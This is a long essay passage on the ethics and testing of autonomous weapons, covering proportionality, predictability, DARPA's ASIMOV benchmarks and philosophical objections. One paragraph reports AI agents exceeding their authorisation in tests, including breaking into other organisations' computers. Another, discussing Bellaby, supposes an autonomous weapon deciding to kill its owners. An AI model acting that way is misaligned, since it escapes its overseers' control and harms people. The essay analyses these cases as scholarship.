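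One could try to express both sides of the comparison in lives. Suppose that destroying the command centre would probably save 30 of the attacker's own soldiers, though this estimate is uncertain because the enemy may have a second command centre. The programmer must then decide how many civilian deaths a saved soldier can justify, and no information about the building can settle that. If the answer is one, the limit is 30 and the bomb is acceptable. If one civilian death requires five saved soldiers, the limit is 6. On a day when ten civilians are inside, the bomb would exceed that limit and the drone would not.

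The governor's military necessity score, from 1 to 5, doesn't solve this. A target with a score of 4 matters more than one with a score of 2, but not twice as much, and the score has no natural equivalent in deaths. Somebody decided which category of harm goes with each score. Software could apply that decision more consistently than several tired officers would, which has some value, but it could also apply a bad decision consistently.

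Umbrello and colleagues would program only the law of war and the rules of engagement, leaving out moral theory. But applying the law still takes moral judgement, because it requires the attacker to assess proportionality. The paper quotes Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator, who wrote in 2013 that the proportionality rule depends largely on "subjective estimates of value", and adds that such estimates need some moral structure behind them.

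Human commanders have no common unit either, and two honest ones may disagree about the same strike, so the lack of a unit doesn't prove that people are better at judging proportionality. But a commander can at least consider the case in front of her, ask a lawyer and defend her answer, whereas a programmer has to choose a rate for attacks that nobody has yet imagined. As a compromise, the commander could set the limit for one attack and the weapon could count the people. This would suit the command centre if the strike followed within minutes. If the enemy's staff had moved out the day before, the strike would bring almost no military advantage, but the weapon would still have permission to kill 20 civilians. Commanders could reduce this danger by making each limit expire after a short time.

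### Better than which soldier?

Arkin compares machines with soldiers as they are, including the angry and exhausted ones. This is reasonable if the army would otherwise send those soldiers. But an army that can spend years developing a weapon can also train its soldiers better and supervise them more closely, and the brigade in Iraq improved after a training session of 90 minutes at most. A fair comparison would assume that some of the same effort went into improving the soldiers.

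A fair comparison should also give the human the same equipment. Arkin's best point was that a machine can wait because it doesn't fear death, but the operator of a remote-controlled drone is in no danger either. She can use the same radar and slow, cautious approach to the checkpoint. Most of the machine's advantage then comes from distance and good sensors, and an army can have both without removing the person. However, Arkin cites abuses involving Predator and Reaper drones under human control, and he worries about "numbed killing" by people far from their victims. The 2006 survey questioned troops serving in Iraq, so it can't show how common these problems are among remote crews.

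The classifier could outperform a human operator and still be unfit for the job. Suppose that a person watching the market through the drone's camera correctly identifies 90% of the combatants and mistakes 2% of the civilians for combatants. She would select 18 combatants and about 20 civilians, so more than half of her selections would be civilians. For the classifier, the share is a third, which is better, but shooting everyone on either list would be unlawful.

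The operator and the software might do better together. If she checked the 29 people the software flagged, and rejected nine in ten of the civilians while keeping 95% of the combatants, about 18 combatants and one civilian would remain. Making the classifier's false-alarm rate ten times lower would have roughly the same effect. The operator's check would only work this well if she made different mistakes from the software and had time to look properly. If she has four seconds per person and a supervisor who dislikes delays, she may simply approve the list.

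Jamming can make this combination impossible. The commander then has to choose between letting the drone continue alone, using another weapon, sending soldiers and waiting. The drone might be the least harmful option against a tank on an empty road and the most harmful in the market, so a general ranking of machines and soldiers would be of little use to a commander even if somebody could produce one.

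Researchers could test the parts of the problem that have clear answers by showing soldiers and software the same recordings, with civilians and combatants in realistic proportions. They would count how often each mistakes civilians for combatants and combatants for civilians. Actors could stage surrenders, including clumsy ones. To show a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 error-free cases, as with the road drone's abort command, and 3,000 pictures of the same 50 people would not count as 3,000 cases. Soldiers and software should also be free to wait or ask for a closer look, since "I can't tell" is the right answer in many of these scenes. Even then, the scores would apply only to conditions like those in the test.

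In a written exam, a language model might correctly explain the rule on surrender, or apply it to a paragraph stating that a man has raised his hands. A drone would have to detect the raised hands from shaky camera footage, which the exam would not test. Proportionality is also hard to test because there is no authoritative set of correct answers. Testers could ask a panel of military lawyers to judge a hundred imaginary strikes, but if the lawyers split six to four on a case, a machine that agrees with the majority may still be wrong. Testers can at least check for consistency. If a system rejects a strike on a building with 5 civilians inside, it should not approve the same strike with 50 inside.

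## How predictable can such a weapon be?

A system could judge a hundred hypothetical strikes consistently and still surprise the people who launch it on a real one. Supporters and critics often mean different things when they argue about predictability. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*, American officials told a United Nations meeting in 2026 that AI and automation can "make the use of force more precise and accurate". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes such weapons as opaque and unpredictable. Both could be right about the same drone, which might hit within a metre of its aim point every time even though its commander cannot tell which vehicle it will aim at.

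*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes the usual demand that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. But *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's article about the study, notes "significant ambiguity" over what it means for a system to be predictable. This is partly because people use the word for at least four different ideas.

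### Determinism, reliability and two kinds of predictability

A system is deterministic if the same input, in the same internal state, always produces the same output. It is reliable if it usually does its intended job under stated conditions. It is technically predictable if people can work out beforehand what it will do with a given input. A weapon is operationally predictable if people can foresee the outcome of a real attack well enough to decide whether to launch, even though nobody knows the inputs in advance.

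A land mine that explodes under any load above 10 kilograms is deterministic and, if properly made, reliable. An engineer can say exactly what it will do when a soldier, a child or a sheep steps on it, but nobody can say which of them will, or whether that will happen next week or in thirty years.

The cemetery rule in Arkin's ethical governor is also deterministic, and anyone who has read it and knows whether two statements are true can predict its verdict. It can still be unreliable. If a clerk has entered the cemetery's coordinates wrongly, the rule will fail to protect the mourners every time, and anyone who has noticed the mistake can predict the failure.

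A learned classifier, like the one that sorted people in the market, usually has its parameters fixed after training, so it gives the same image the same label, apart from tiny rounding differences between chips. It may also be reliable. But an engineer can't work out the label for a new photograph by reading millions of parameters, and has to run the program. She may know from past tests that it will wrongly flag about 1% of civilians, but not which ones.

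A weapon can be operationally predictable without being deterministic. Suppose a ship's gun varies its bursts at random while firing at missiles far out at sea. Nobody can predict the next burst, but the captain knows what the gun will hit because the missiles are the only things there.

### Why a fixed rule can still surprise people

The governor allows an attack only if the software's confidence in its identification of the target passes a threshold. Suppose a farm truck looks a little like a rocket launcher and, as the light changes, the confidence passes the threshold in 2% of camera frames. If one such frame is enough, and the frames are independent, the chance of a mistaken attack within 100 frames is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Under the same rule, a mistake becomes more likely the longer the software watches the truck. Requiring several such frames in a row would reduce the risk, but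 by less than if the frames were independent, because neighbouring frames, like repeated looks at the market, tend to share errors.

A weapon's surroundings also change. The road drone from the section on value sensitive design can arm its warhead only inside a strip that excludes the village. If families who have fled the village put up tents inside the strip, the boundary no longer protects them as its designers intended, even though the software still enforces it correctly. An enemy can cause a similar failure by broadcasting false satellite navigation signals, so that the drone calculates that it is inside the strip when it is over the houses.

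Surprises can also come from several weapons acting together. Suppose two drones share the rule "attack the nearest armoured vehicle unless another drone has claimed it". One drone claims a vehicle, but jamming blocks its message. Both drones follow the rule and attack the vehicle, the second arriving ten minutes later, when villagers are pulling out the wounded. Testers would struggle to try every combination even in a small group, since ten drones that can each be in five states have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint states. DARPA has invited proposals for a programme on "controlled emergence", which is meant to develop the theory for directing groups of AI agents.

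### What learning adds

People who write a fixed rule know which facts it uses, but a network may rely on something that nobody intended. If most military trucks in the training pictures had mud on their tyres, the network may have learned to treat mud as a sign of a military vehicle. It may then mislabel a clean military truck or a muddy tractor, and testers won't notice the problem if their own pictures come from the same muddy training ground. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that poor or biased data may lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists the misclassification of targets in unfamiliar conditions among the dangers of modern AI weapons.

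Updates make such a weapon less predictable. If an army retrains its drones every month on new footage, the drone that flies in June differs slightly from the one that passed its tests in May. The update may make it better at recognizing tanks but worse at recognizing ambulances. Arkin's group avoided part of this problem by not letting the governor learn during a mission.

Some of the evidence on learned systems comes from robots that carry no weapons. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether leading AI models respect safety limits, such as those on force and reach, when they control a robot's body. *ARC* (2026) reports that every model broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and camera images at once. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that general-purpose AI agents had gone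 beyond what they were authorised to do in tests, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. Those agents were not fielded weapons, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often a drone would attack the wrong target.

Engineers can sometimes prove facts about a network's behavior instead of only testing it. For example, they may be able to prove that no change in brightness below a certain size will switch the network's label for one particular image from "ambulance" to "tank". An analysis of AI in nuclear command that appeared on The Republic of Agora (2025) says that proving a system will never fail under standard operating conditions, once a dream, is becoming possible for certain classes of problem. But Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* counts AI among the "unassurable technologies" that should not be used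 in nuclear command.

The two disagree less once the scope of a proof is clear. A theorem about brightness holds for every change in brightness within the limit, which no number of tests could show. It doesn't cover smoke, or a canvas sheet over half of the ambulance, and standard operating conditions are rare in war.

### Predictable to whom?

An enemy can also exploit predictability. The road drone's warhead can arm only between 23:00 and 04:00. An enemy who learns this will drive his convoys at 04:30, and he could learn it by watching the road for a few weeks, without stealing any code. If he learns of the cemetery rule, he can park ammunition trucks among the graves.

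The army can keep its prohibitions fixed and vary everything else. Suppose that the drone can watch the road for one of the five permitted hours each night, and that a convoy takes one of those hours to pass. If the drone always flies at midnight, a convoy that leaves at one o'clock is always safe. If the army picks the hour at random each night, the convoy has a one in five chance of meeting the drone. Over ten nights with one convoy each, the chance that the drone meets at least one is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The random choice denies the enemy a safe hour, and the commander loses little by it because she still knows where and when the warhead can't arm.

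Learned recognition is harder to vary. Drones with the same network make the same mistakes, whereas soldiers make different ones. If an enemy finds a pattern of paint that makes the network label a tank as a bus, they can paint every tank that way. They could also make the network label a bus as a tank, so that the drones attack it.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Testing can establish how reliable a weapon is under particular conditions. The calculation behind the road drone's 299 abort commands extends to any number n of independent trials. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate p, at 95% confidence, is

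p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

3,000 trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. The true rate may be much lower, but a design can also pass by luck. If a ministry runs this test on twenty designs that each fail once in a thousand attempts on average, each has about a 5% chance of a clean result, so about one should pass.

A few failures weaken the result quickly:

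| Failures in 3,000 trials | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | about 1 in 630 |
| 2 | about 1 in 480 |
| 5 | about 1 in 285 |

If engineers repair the software after a failure and rerun the same 3,000 scenes, a clean result may show only that the software now handles those scenes.

Near-copies count for less, as with the 3,000 pictures of the same 50 people. If testers make a hundred versions of each of 30 recordings, and all versions of a recording tend to succeed or fail together, they have roughly 30 trials rather than 3,000, and the upper bound is about 1 in 10.

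Most important, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. Say that 2,700 of the trials took place on clear days and 300 in fog, all without a failure. For fog alone, the upper bound is 1 in 100. Nobody tested the weapon in snow, so there is no bound for snow, and the overall figure doesn't show that the weapon would be reliable in a winter campaign.

UNIDIR's *A Limit to Safety* (2023), which is about nuclear weapons, makes a comparison with commercial aircraft, which hardly anyone would board if the chance of a crash were 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. It also illustrates the problem of induction with a story that the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb adapted from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A farmer feeds a turkey every day for 1,000 days, and the turkey grows steadily more confident until the farmer kills it just before Thanksgiving. By the formula above, the turkey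 could have claimed 95% confidence that the risk on any morning was below 0.3%. The arithmetic would have been correct, but the next morning was not like the others. An enemy will likewise try to make the first day of a war different from the tests.

Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials, but people have to choose which situations to simulate. *Assured autonomy* (2025) cautions that digital twins, which are detailed simulations of a system and its surroundings, reinforce average-case behaviour unless their designers build them to generate rare events and worst cases.

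### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

In January 2024, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited researchers to develop benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready a given autonomous weapon is to carry it out. DARPA planned two 12-month phases. The programme does not build weapons or write software for them, so it is closer to a driving test than to the novelist Isaac Asimov's search for unifying laws of robotics, to which The New Republic likened it.

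DARPA compares ASIMOV's approach to the American electrical code. An inspector checks a factory's wiring against the sections of the code that concern factories. Similarly, ASIMOV's researchers would write criteria for autonomous weapons, apply them to a mission such as finding a ground target from the air, and score the software that attempts it. The scores would be Autonomy Readiness Levels, modelled on the scale that engineers have used since the 1970s to rate a technology's maturity. The levels would follow the Defense Department's five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

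The call for proposals also sets targets for the benchmarks themselves. Coverage is the share of cases that a benchmark can score correctly. If it can correctly score 800 of 1,000 cases, coverage is 80%. Repeatability is the share of similar cases that receive the correct level. If 30 of 50 nearly identical scenes get the same score, repeatability is 60%.

| Target | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
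| Coverage | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | 68% | 95% |

A benchmark could therefore meet the first target for repeatability while giving the wrong level to almost a third of slightly altered scenes. Whoever chooses those scenes must also make sure that the alterations don't matter morally. For example, switching from an infrared camera to radar probably shouldn't change a mission's difficulty, but adding one small figure at the roadside should.

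DARPA wants evaluators to see the software's intermediate steps, through what it calls test ports, as well as its final decision, because a drone may hold fire for a bad reason. If it spares a school bus because the sun has blinded its camera, it has behaved correctly by luck and may hit the next bus. DARPA hopes that evaluators will one day sort decisions into "ethical true positives", false positives and so on, much as they now sort a classifier's answers. The scenarios were to become harder over time, with worse communications, changed rules of engagement, enemy deception and, in the second phase, perfidy.

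### Seven contracts

On 19 December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contract holders: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

The teams start from different ideas. Kitware (2024), a software company with a $3.9 million contract, planned to break military values down into behaviour that evaluators can observe, and to test it in hundreds of synthetic scenarios. Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on a framework that uses a language model to alter a scenario a little at a time, which should show at what point a system's behaviour goes wrong. Their team also has experience with formal methods, which are mathematical proof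 techniques. The University of New South Wales is working with Arizona State University on a project called "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". The project's leader, Deane-Peter Baker, wants to evaluate particular systems instead of debating such weapons in general, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The readiness score that Arkin and Wagner are developing with Lockheed Martin engineers appears to be part of that company's contract.

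The competing teams are not fully independent. Duality AI (2025) announced that it was supplying its Falcon simulator to both CoVar and Kitware. If Falcon renders crowds or smoke unrealistically, both teams could reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement would seem to confirm it.

DARPA has not been entirely consistent about openness. In its call for proposals, it expected that researchers would need its permission to publish, because results might reveal what military systems can do. In its December announcement, it promised public work and tools that anyone could use. In June 2026, DARPA's public account of the programme still gave no overall results or change of status, and no later announcement seems to have appeared by early October. If the second phase went ahead on the original timetable, it would end around the turn of the year.

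### The drone that marked targets near bystanders

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports the most concrete published result. The paper credits DARPA without naming ASIMOV, but the team includes Kitware and several of its ASIMOV partners. They break the five principles down into 135 items that a simulator can measure, such as whether a drone detects a vehicle in at least half the frames where the vehicle should be visible.

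Diller and colleagues tried this on a simple program for a small drone that searches for equipment such as a mobile radar. In 215 simulated set-ups, they varied the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, how many civilians there were and how close they stood. The drone recognised both civilians and enemies well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders, even in easy set-ups, and they conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

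This drone would have done well on a test of recognition alone, because its software detected the bystanders. The software then failed to take them into account, which is the kind of fault an army would want to find before a war. Finding no failures would have been weaker evidence, since even 215 independent runs without one would only have supported an upper bound of about 1 in 72 on the failure rate.

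The scoring method gives each measured item a difficulty from 0 to 100. Each run produces a score, which is the difficulty of the easiest item the drone passed, and a "confidence", which is the share of items it passed. In a worked example, the drone first passes items with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, so it scores 30 with 100% confidence. In a second run it fails the easiest item, so its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67%. Diller and colleagues chose this method to record difficulty and success separately, and it works if the reader looks at both numbers. But a purchasing office that used the score alone could rank a drone higher because it failed an easy task.

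It is also unclear how much of the difficulty is ethical. The ratings in the vehicle-detection example cover rain, fog, the drone's altitude and the time of day, which make it harder to see but not harder to decide what to do. The soldiers at the funeral would be just as troubling a target in clear daylight. In its call, DARPA asked for a way to evaluate ethical performance independently of technical performance, and this example doesn't separate them.

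### Ethics or conformity?

DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme page defines military operational values as the principles, standards or qualities that military personnel consider important and that guide their actions. It emphasises following the commander's intent. The benchmarks also draw on IHL and the rules of engagement. A high score would therefore show that a weapon conforms to rules and values the American military accepts. Someone who thinks the law tolerates too many civilian deaths could accept the score as accurate and still reject the weapon.

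The score is still useful, just as a crash test result is worth reading for car buyers even though it doesn't measure whether the car is good for society. The finding about bystanders matters to almost anyone who wants to protect them, whatever their moral theory. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), on language models that advise military commanders, similarly treats benchmarks as necessary but insufficient, because they cannot settle disputes about lawful action and human dignity or fully predict behaviour in real conditions.

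The problem is sharper when a benchmark combines several values into one number. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, compared ways of doing this at the University of New South Wales, with partial funding from the US Defense Department. They used artificial data on an autonomous weapon in two scenarios, with average values for force protection (the military advantage of attacking) and proportionality (how far ethical considerations permit it):

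| | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Scenario 2 | 8 | 10 |

A higher total means that the scenario is more favourable for using the weapon. If proportionality and force protection count equally, scenario 1 scores higher, by 9.5 to 9. One of the three methods gives proportionality 93% of the weight, and scenario 2 then scores higher, by 9.86 to 4.77, although the weapon and the battlefield are the same. The order switches when force protection has a weight of 6/13, or about 46%.

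Proportionality gets 93% of the weight because the method compares how the simulated results vary between scenarios with what an expert expected, and gives the most weight to the value for which the two differ most. The figure doesn't reflect anyone's judgement of how much proportionality matters. The researchers also reason that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario, because then they don't help distinguish the scenarios. This makes some sense for choosing between two options, but it would be perverse for deciding whether to use the weapon at all, since a weapon that killed many civilians in every scenario would receive a score in which their deaths hardly counted. Akay and colleagues assume that a human has approved the ethical measures beforehand and will choose the final course of action. But they also suggest that an autonomous system could use the method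 itself when deciding whether to fire, and then nobody would be there to notice what the weights had left out.

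## Does it matter that the weapon is not a moral agent?

Some philosophers would object to such a weapon even if its weights left nothing out. An armed drone might be guarding a bridge when an enemy corporal walks towards the bridge with a rifle on his shoulder and explosives in his pack. The drone gives him time to surrender, and shoots him when he doesn't. He was a lawful target, no civilian was near, and a human sentry would have fired too, so objections about accuracy don't apply. Critics may still feel it was wrong for the drone to kill a man without understanding what it was doing.

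Philosophers call an objection of this kind deontological. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, use the word for any objection that would hold even if the weapon achieved a just aim with the fewest casualties on all sides. A common version runs like this:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if someone judges the killing on moral reasons.
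2. A machine that follows coded rules makes no such judgement.
3. So its killings lack something that permissible killing requires.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the first premise requires only that *someone* judges the killing, and an officer sent the drone to the bridge. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022) separates the "macro-choice" of the person who programs a weapon to attack enemy combatants from the machine's "micro-choice" of one combatant over another. The officer decided that the drone could kill armed enemies who approached the bridge, but nobody decided that it should kill this corporal. The argument works only if the first premise requires a judgement about him in particular.

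### Must anyone judge the killing?

Philosophers also disagree about the first premise. Leveringhaus describes two traditions. One goes back to Thomas Aquinas and makes the permissibility of killing depend on the killer's intentions. The other makes it depend on whether the target has made himself liable to attack by being responsible for a threat. On this second view, the corporal is liable because he is about to blow up a bridge, and it doesn't matter what his attacker was thinking or whether it had a mind.

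Suppose a bored human sentry shoots the corporal to pass the time, without wondering who he is. Most people would think badly of the sentry. It is less obvious that he has done the corporal an injustice, since a conscientious sentry would have shot him too. The killer's judgement therefore matters to what we think of the killer, but someone who wants to ban the drone for the corporal's sake has to show that the corporal was owed that judgement.

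Hardly anyone disputes that the second premise holds for present machines. In Moor's terms, they are at most explicit ethical agents, which apply rules without understanding them. People do disagree about whether a machine designed differently could make moral judgements, and whether moral agency requires understanding.

### Can rules capture moral judgement?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) write in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that public aversion to autonomous weapons is strong, but the philosophical arguments for it often lack substance. They offer two objections that they find compelling.

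One argument is that nobody can fully codify moral judgement. However long a list of rules is, following it will sometimes be wrong, and it takes judgement to notice when. Philosophers from rival schools accept something like this. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that no rule of conduct can be written so that it never needs exceptions. On Kant's theory, a person needs judgement even to work out which principle she is about to act on. A machine that only has rules will apply them even when doing so is wrong.

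Skerker and his co-authors separate three kinds of mistake. A soldier makes an empirical mistake if he takes a camera for a gun, and a practical mistake if he knows what to do but reacts too late. He makes a moral mistake if he has all the facts and still weighs them wrongly. Better sensors and faster processors should reduce the empirical and practical mistakes, but on this argument they won't remove the moral ones.

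Suppose the corporal at the bridge is a frightened fifteen-year-old whose officers gave him a uniform that morning. He may still be a lawful target, and a rule that allows fire at armed enemies would also allow fire at him. A wise sentry might fire a warning shot, or let him get closer and shout to him. Engineers could add a rule about children, but they would then need others for a man who is drunk, or one who is walking towards the bridge to surrender and hasn't yet put his rifle down.

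However, it doesn't follow that a list of rules is never good enough. Engineers can write crude rules that err towards holding fire, such as one that forbids any attack within 200 metres of a house. The missing exceptions then mostly cost the army targets. A rule can also be good enough if few kinds of situation can arise. A missile makes no moral judgement, and nobody minds as long as the person who fires it has judged that particular attack. A sea mine is a harder case, since "explode when a hull passes" is a terrible summary of when it is right to sink a ship. People who accept mines in a closed military channel presumably do so because nothing else sails there. The codifiability argument therefore weakens as the setting narrows, and it is at its strongest against a weapon that looks for people in a town. (Whether anyone could code the rule of proportionality in particular is a practical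 question as well as a philosophical one.)

The argument may still apply to a neural network, even though it doesn't work from written rules, because Purves and colleagues think that moral judgement takes more than producing the right answers. They say it might require abilities such as moral imagination, perceiving a fact *as* a moral consideration, and revising principles and intuitions in the light of each other. Someone who trains a network until it matches the verdicts of wise soldiers could reply that how it does so no longer matters. Defenders of the argument would then have to explain what is wrong with a machine that always gets the right answer.

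### Acting for the right reasons

Their other objection is meant to do this. On the leading theories, a person acts for a reason only if she has suitable beliefs and desires, or if she takes some fact to count in favour of what she does. A machine has neither kind of mental state, and probably cannot have one without consciousness. If so, the drone did not shoot the corporal for the reason that he threatened the bridge, as a sentry would have, and it cannot kill for the right reasons even if it kills only the right people.

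Purves and colleagues use two imaginary soldiers to show why this might matter. One is a racist who joins the army to kill members of a group he hates. The other is a sociopath who is unmoved by other people's deaths. Both obey every order and shoot only lawful targets, so the results are the same as with ordinary soldiers. Most people would still be uneasy about sending them to war. Christian thinkers since Augustine have also held that a soldier should fight with the right intention. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because neither responds to moral reasons as moral reasons, so it should make us uneasy too.

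Our unease about the sociopath may instead come from expecting that a real one would commit atrocities when nobody was watching. The example stipulates that he won't, but people may still react as if he might. An army could test a machine thousands of times and examine its logs, but it can't test a recruit's conscience that way.

Two of the three philosophers, writing later with Skerker, acknowledged a further difficulty. A machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones, so if most soldiers killed out of hatred, a concern for motives would favour replacing them with machines. Whether it does depends on why soldiers actually shoot, and the Army survey from Iraq doesn't settle that because it measured attitudes and mistreatment.

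The right-reasons objection doesn't apply to missiles, because the person who fires one can do so for good reasons. Oddly, it does apply to a "smart" mine that can distinguish soldiers from children, since that mine selects its targets, but not to an ordinary mine that kills whoever steps on it. Purves and his co-authors accept this, but they don't conclude that armies should stick to ordinary mines, because the children those mines kill matter far more than the objection. Some soldiers also have bad motives, but an army can't screen out every sociopath and has to tolerate the few who get in. That excuse wouldn't cover recruiting large numbers of them on purpose, and it doesn't cover buying autonomous weapons, which is also a deliberate choice.

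In the philosophers' terms, their objection gives a *pro tanto* reason against every such killing. Other reasons can outweigh it, for instance if the machine makes far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They do not argue for an absolute prohibition.

### The combatants' contract

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins try to find a basis for the objection that doesn't depend on soldiers' motives. They start by asking why a sentry and a corporal who have never met are permitted to kill each other at all.

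They answer that everyone has a duty to help protect other people's rights, and that much of this protection comes from just institutions. Supporting those institutions means giving up certain claims against the people who work for them. For example, a tourist isn't wronged when a foreign police officer lawfully stops her. In war, soldiers can be "modelled as" giving up their claim not to be targeted by the other side's soldiers, who have the same job of protecting their own people, in return for permission to target them. The model describes what a soldier takes on when he volunteers, though he signs no such contract. He still has a claim against wanton killing, needless suffering and attacks by ordinary civilians.

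A person can hold this permission only if she can also bear duties. She must have interests of her own, appreciate other people's rights and be able to judge when to hold back. The paper gives the example of a landlord who has the right to evict a tenant but delays because the tenant has fallen seriously ill. It argues that appreciating what another person's life is worth to them starts with having a life of one's own, with plans that can fail and the expectation of death. A machine could store a rule against shooting the wounded, but it could not understand how that rule differs in kind from a rule about matching shirts and ties.

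The officer therefore can't transfer her permission to the machine. A client who lets an accountant see her tax records has not given him permission to send them to another firm. Similarly, the corporal has permitted only enemy soldiers to attack him. If the drone shoots him, he is wronged even though he was carrying explosives to a bridge, and if he survives he can reasonably resent the officer who deployed it. On this view, every human target of such a weapon is illegitimate.

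Using a gun or missile doesn't breach the contract, because a soldier still targets the enemy. This is true even at a distance: a missile officer on a submarine may never see his victims, but he makes the decision and can think about its weight, if only because he knows that his own country is vulnerable to attack. Bad motives don't automatically breach the contract either, since it requires only the capacity to act on moral reasons. A callous sentry who could have thought about the corporal's life but didn't bother is still a party to it. Dogs, children and sociopaths lack this capacity, so an army that sent them to kill would wrong its enemies. An uncomfortable consequence is that the corporal is wronged if his killer is an undiagnosed sociopath, but not if his killer is a normal man who gave him just as little thought.

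A referee for a philosophy journal raised a dilemma about the weapon. If it is too crude to follow the law of war, it is only a means by which the officer kills, like a gun. If it is good enough to follow the law, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could give it permission to kill them after all. The philosophers reply that a sophisticated weapon might follow the law well because it makes few empirical and practical mistakes, without having any moral understanding. It could then be agent enough to do the killing without being the kind of agent that can receive permission for it.

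However, they grant the point about crude weapons, which is a large concession. An ordinary mine doesn't breach the contract, and presumably neither does a present-day attack drone with a classifier and a few coded rules. The breach would begin only when engineers had made the weapon good at sparing people who surrender. An army could then honour its contract with the enemy by keeping its weapons crude, though it would have other reasons not to, since crude weapons kill civilians. It is hard to see why better recognition should turn an instrument into a third party between the officer and her victim. An accountant who enters his client's figures in a spreadsheet hasn't shown them to a third party, and buying a much better spreadsheet wouldn't change that.

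The contract is also hypothetical, so one can ask what soldiers would agree to. A soldier who expects to be wounded might well prefer an enemy machine that never shoots the wounded to a frightened nineteen-year-old. Skerker and his co-authors would say that he can't cede a right to a machine. But perhaps he could cede it to the officer, with permission to use any weapon that keeps the rules. They answer that the officer doesn't count as the one targeting him, because of the machine's agency, so this dispute too depends on whether the machine is more than a tool.

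They mainly want to explain why so many people find the idea of being killed by a robot grotesque, though one of the three admits in a footnote that he finds it no worse than being killed by a terrorist. They don't defend the moral equality of combatants against its many critics or take a position on whether their objection outweighs the benefits of the weapons.

### Is the weapon just a tool?

Skerker and colleagues report the view of Michael Robillard, who thinks the whole discussion starts from a mistake because a weapon makes no genuine decisions. In his view, it carries out conditional orders that people wrote beforehand, and those people are responsible. If he is right, the designers already made the moral judgement that seems to be missing.

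Skerker and his co-authors reply that soldiers have no contract with designers. If they did, the enemy could lawfully hunt down an elderly engineer because of an aircraft she helped design 30 years ago. This is a fair answer about designers, but not about commanders. The officer who put the drone at the bridge is a combatant, and she chose that weapon for that place.

Leveringhaus offers the best comparison for the commander's case, between an autonomous weapon and a mortar. A soldier who fires a mortar at an enemy position may never find out which of the men there died, or why one died and not another. They died because they were combatants and were where the shell landed. Nobody says that the shell decided who should live. If the mortar doesn't violate the dignity of the men it kills, it is hard to see how a machine does so by choosing one enemy soldier from several.

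The comparison is a good one, but a mortar crew knows more about the strike when it fires than a drone's commander does when she launches the drone. The crew aims at a particular place and the shell lands within a minute or so, so whatever the crew knew about the target is probably still true. A drone that searches a district for six hours may kill someone in circumstances that its commander never considered. She made a moral judgement, but about a situation that may no longer exist. The tool reply is therefore convincing for the bridge, if the officer has just studied who uses it at night and nothing has changed since. It is much less convincing for the market or the village road, however simple the drone's software.

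### Bellaby's dilemma

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, agrees that today's weapons are extensions of the people who use them but does not find this reassuring. He distinguishes between acting autonomously and having autonomy. A machine acts autonomously if nobody supervises its decisions while it works, even though its program limits what it can decide. It has autonomy only if it can reflect on that program, including its most basic assumptions, and reject them.

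A weapon that acts autonomously but is not a moral agent leaves all the responsibility with people. Those people have less and less control, especially if the machine has learned from examples and must extrapolate to cases that its developers never considered. Bellaby thinks that senior officers and politicians would have to accept blame, and if necessary punishment, for choices they could not direct or reasonably predict. The system's complexity also gives them the illusion that the machine made the decision, which makes responsibility easier to avoid.

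A weapon with real autonomy could take responsibility itself, but nobody could rely on it. If its designers gave it respect for life as a first principle, it might value both sides' lives equally and conclude that killing its owners would cause less harm overall. It might also decide that the war was a distraction from hunger or global warming. If the designers prevented it from reaching such conclusions, it would no longer have real autonomy.

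Armies already arm people who can disobey. Bellaby himself says that a soldier can always refuse an order and should refuse an unjust one. Soldiers also sometimes turn their guns on their officers, and armies accept the risk because it is small. Bellaby's autonomous machine is so frightening because of how much he requires of it. It must be able to question everything, including the logic it uses to do so. No human being meets that standard. A decent soldier has commitments she wouldn't seriously consider giving up, and we still regard her as a moral agent. A machine might in principle have similarly settled commitments and still refuse an unlawful order. But nobody knows how to build one, or how its owners could tell that they had succeeded, so this possibility doesn't help anyone who wants to deploy a weapon soon.

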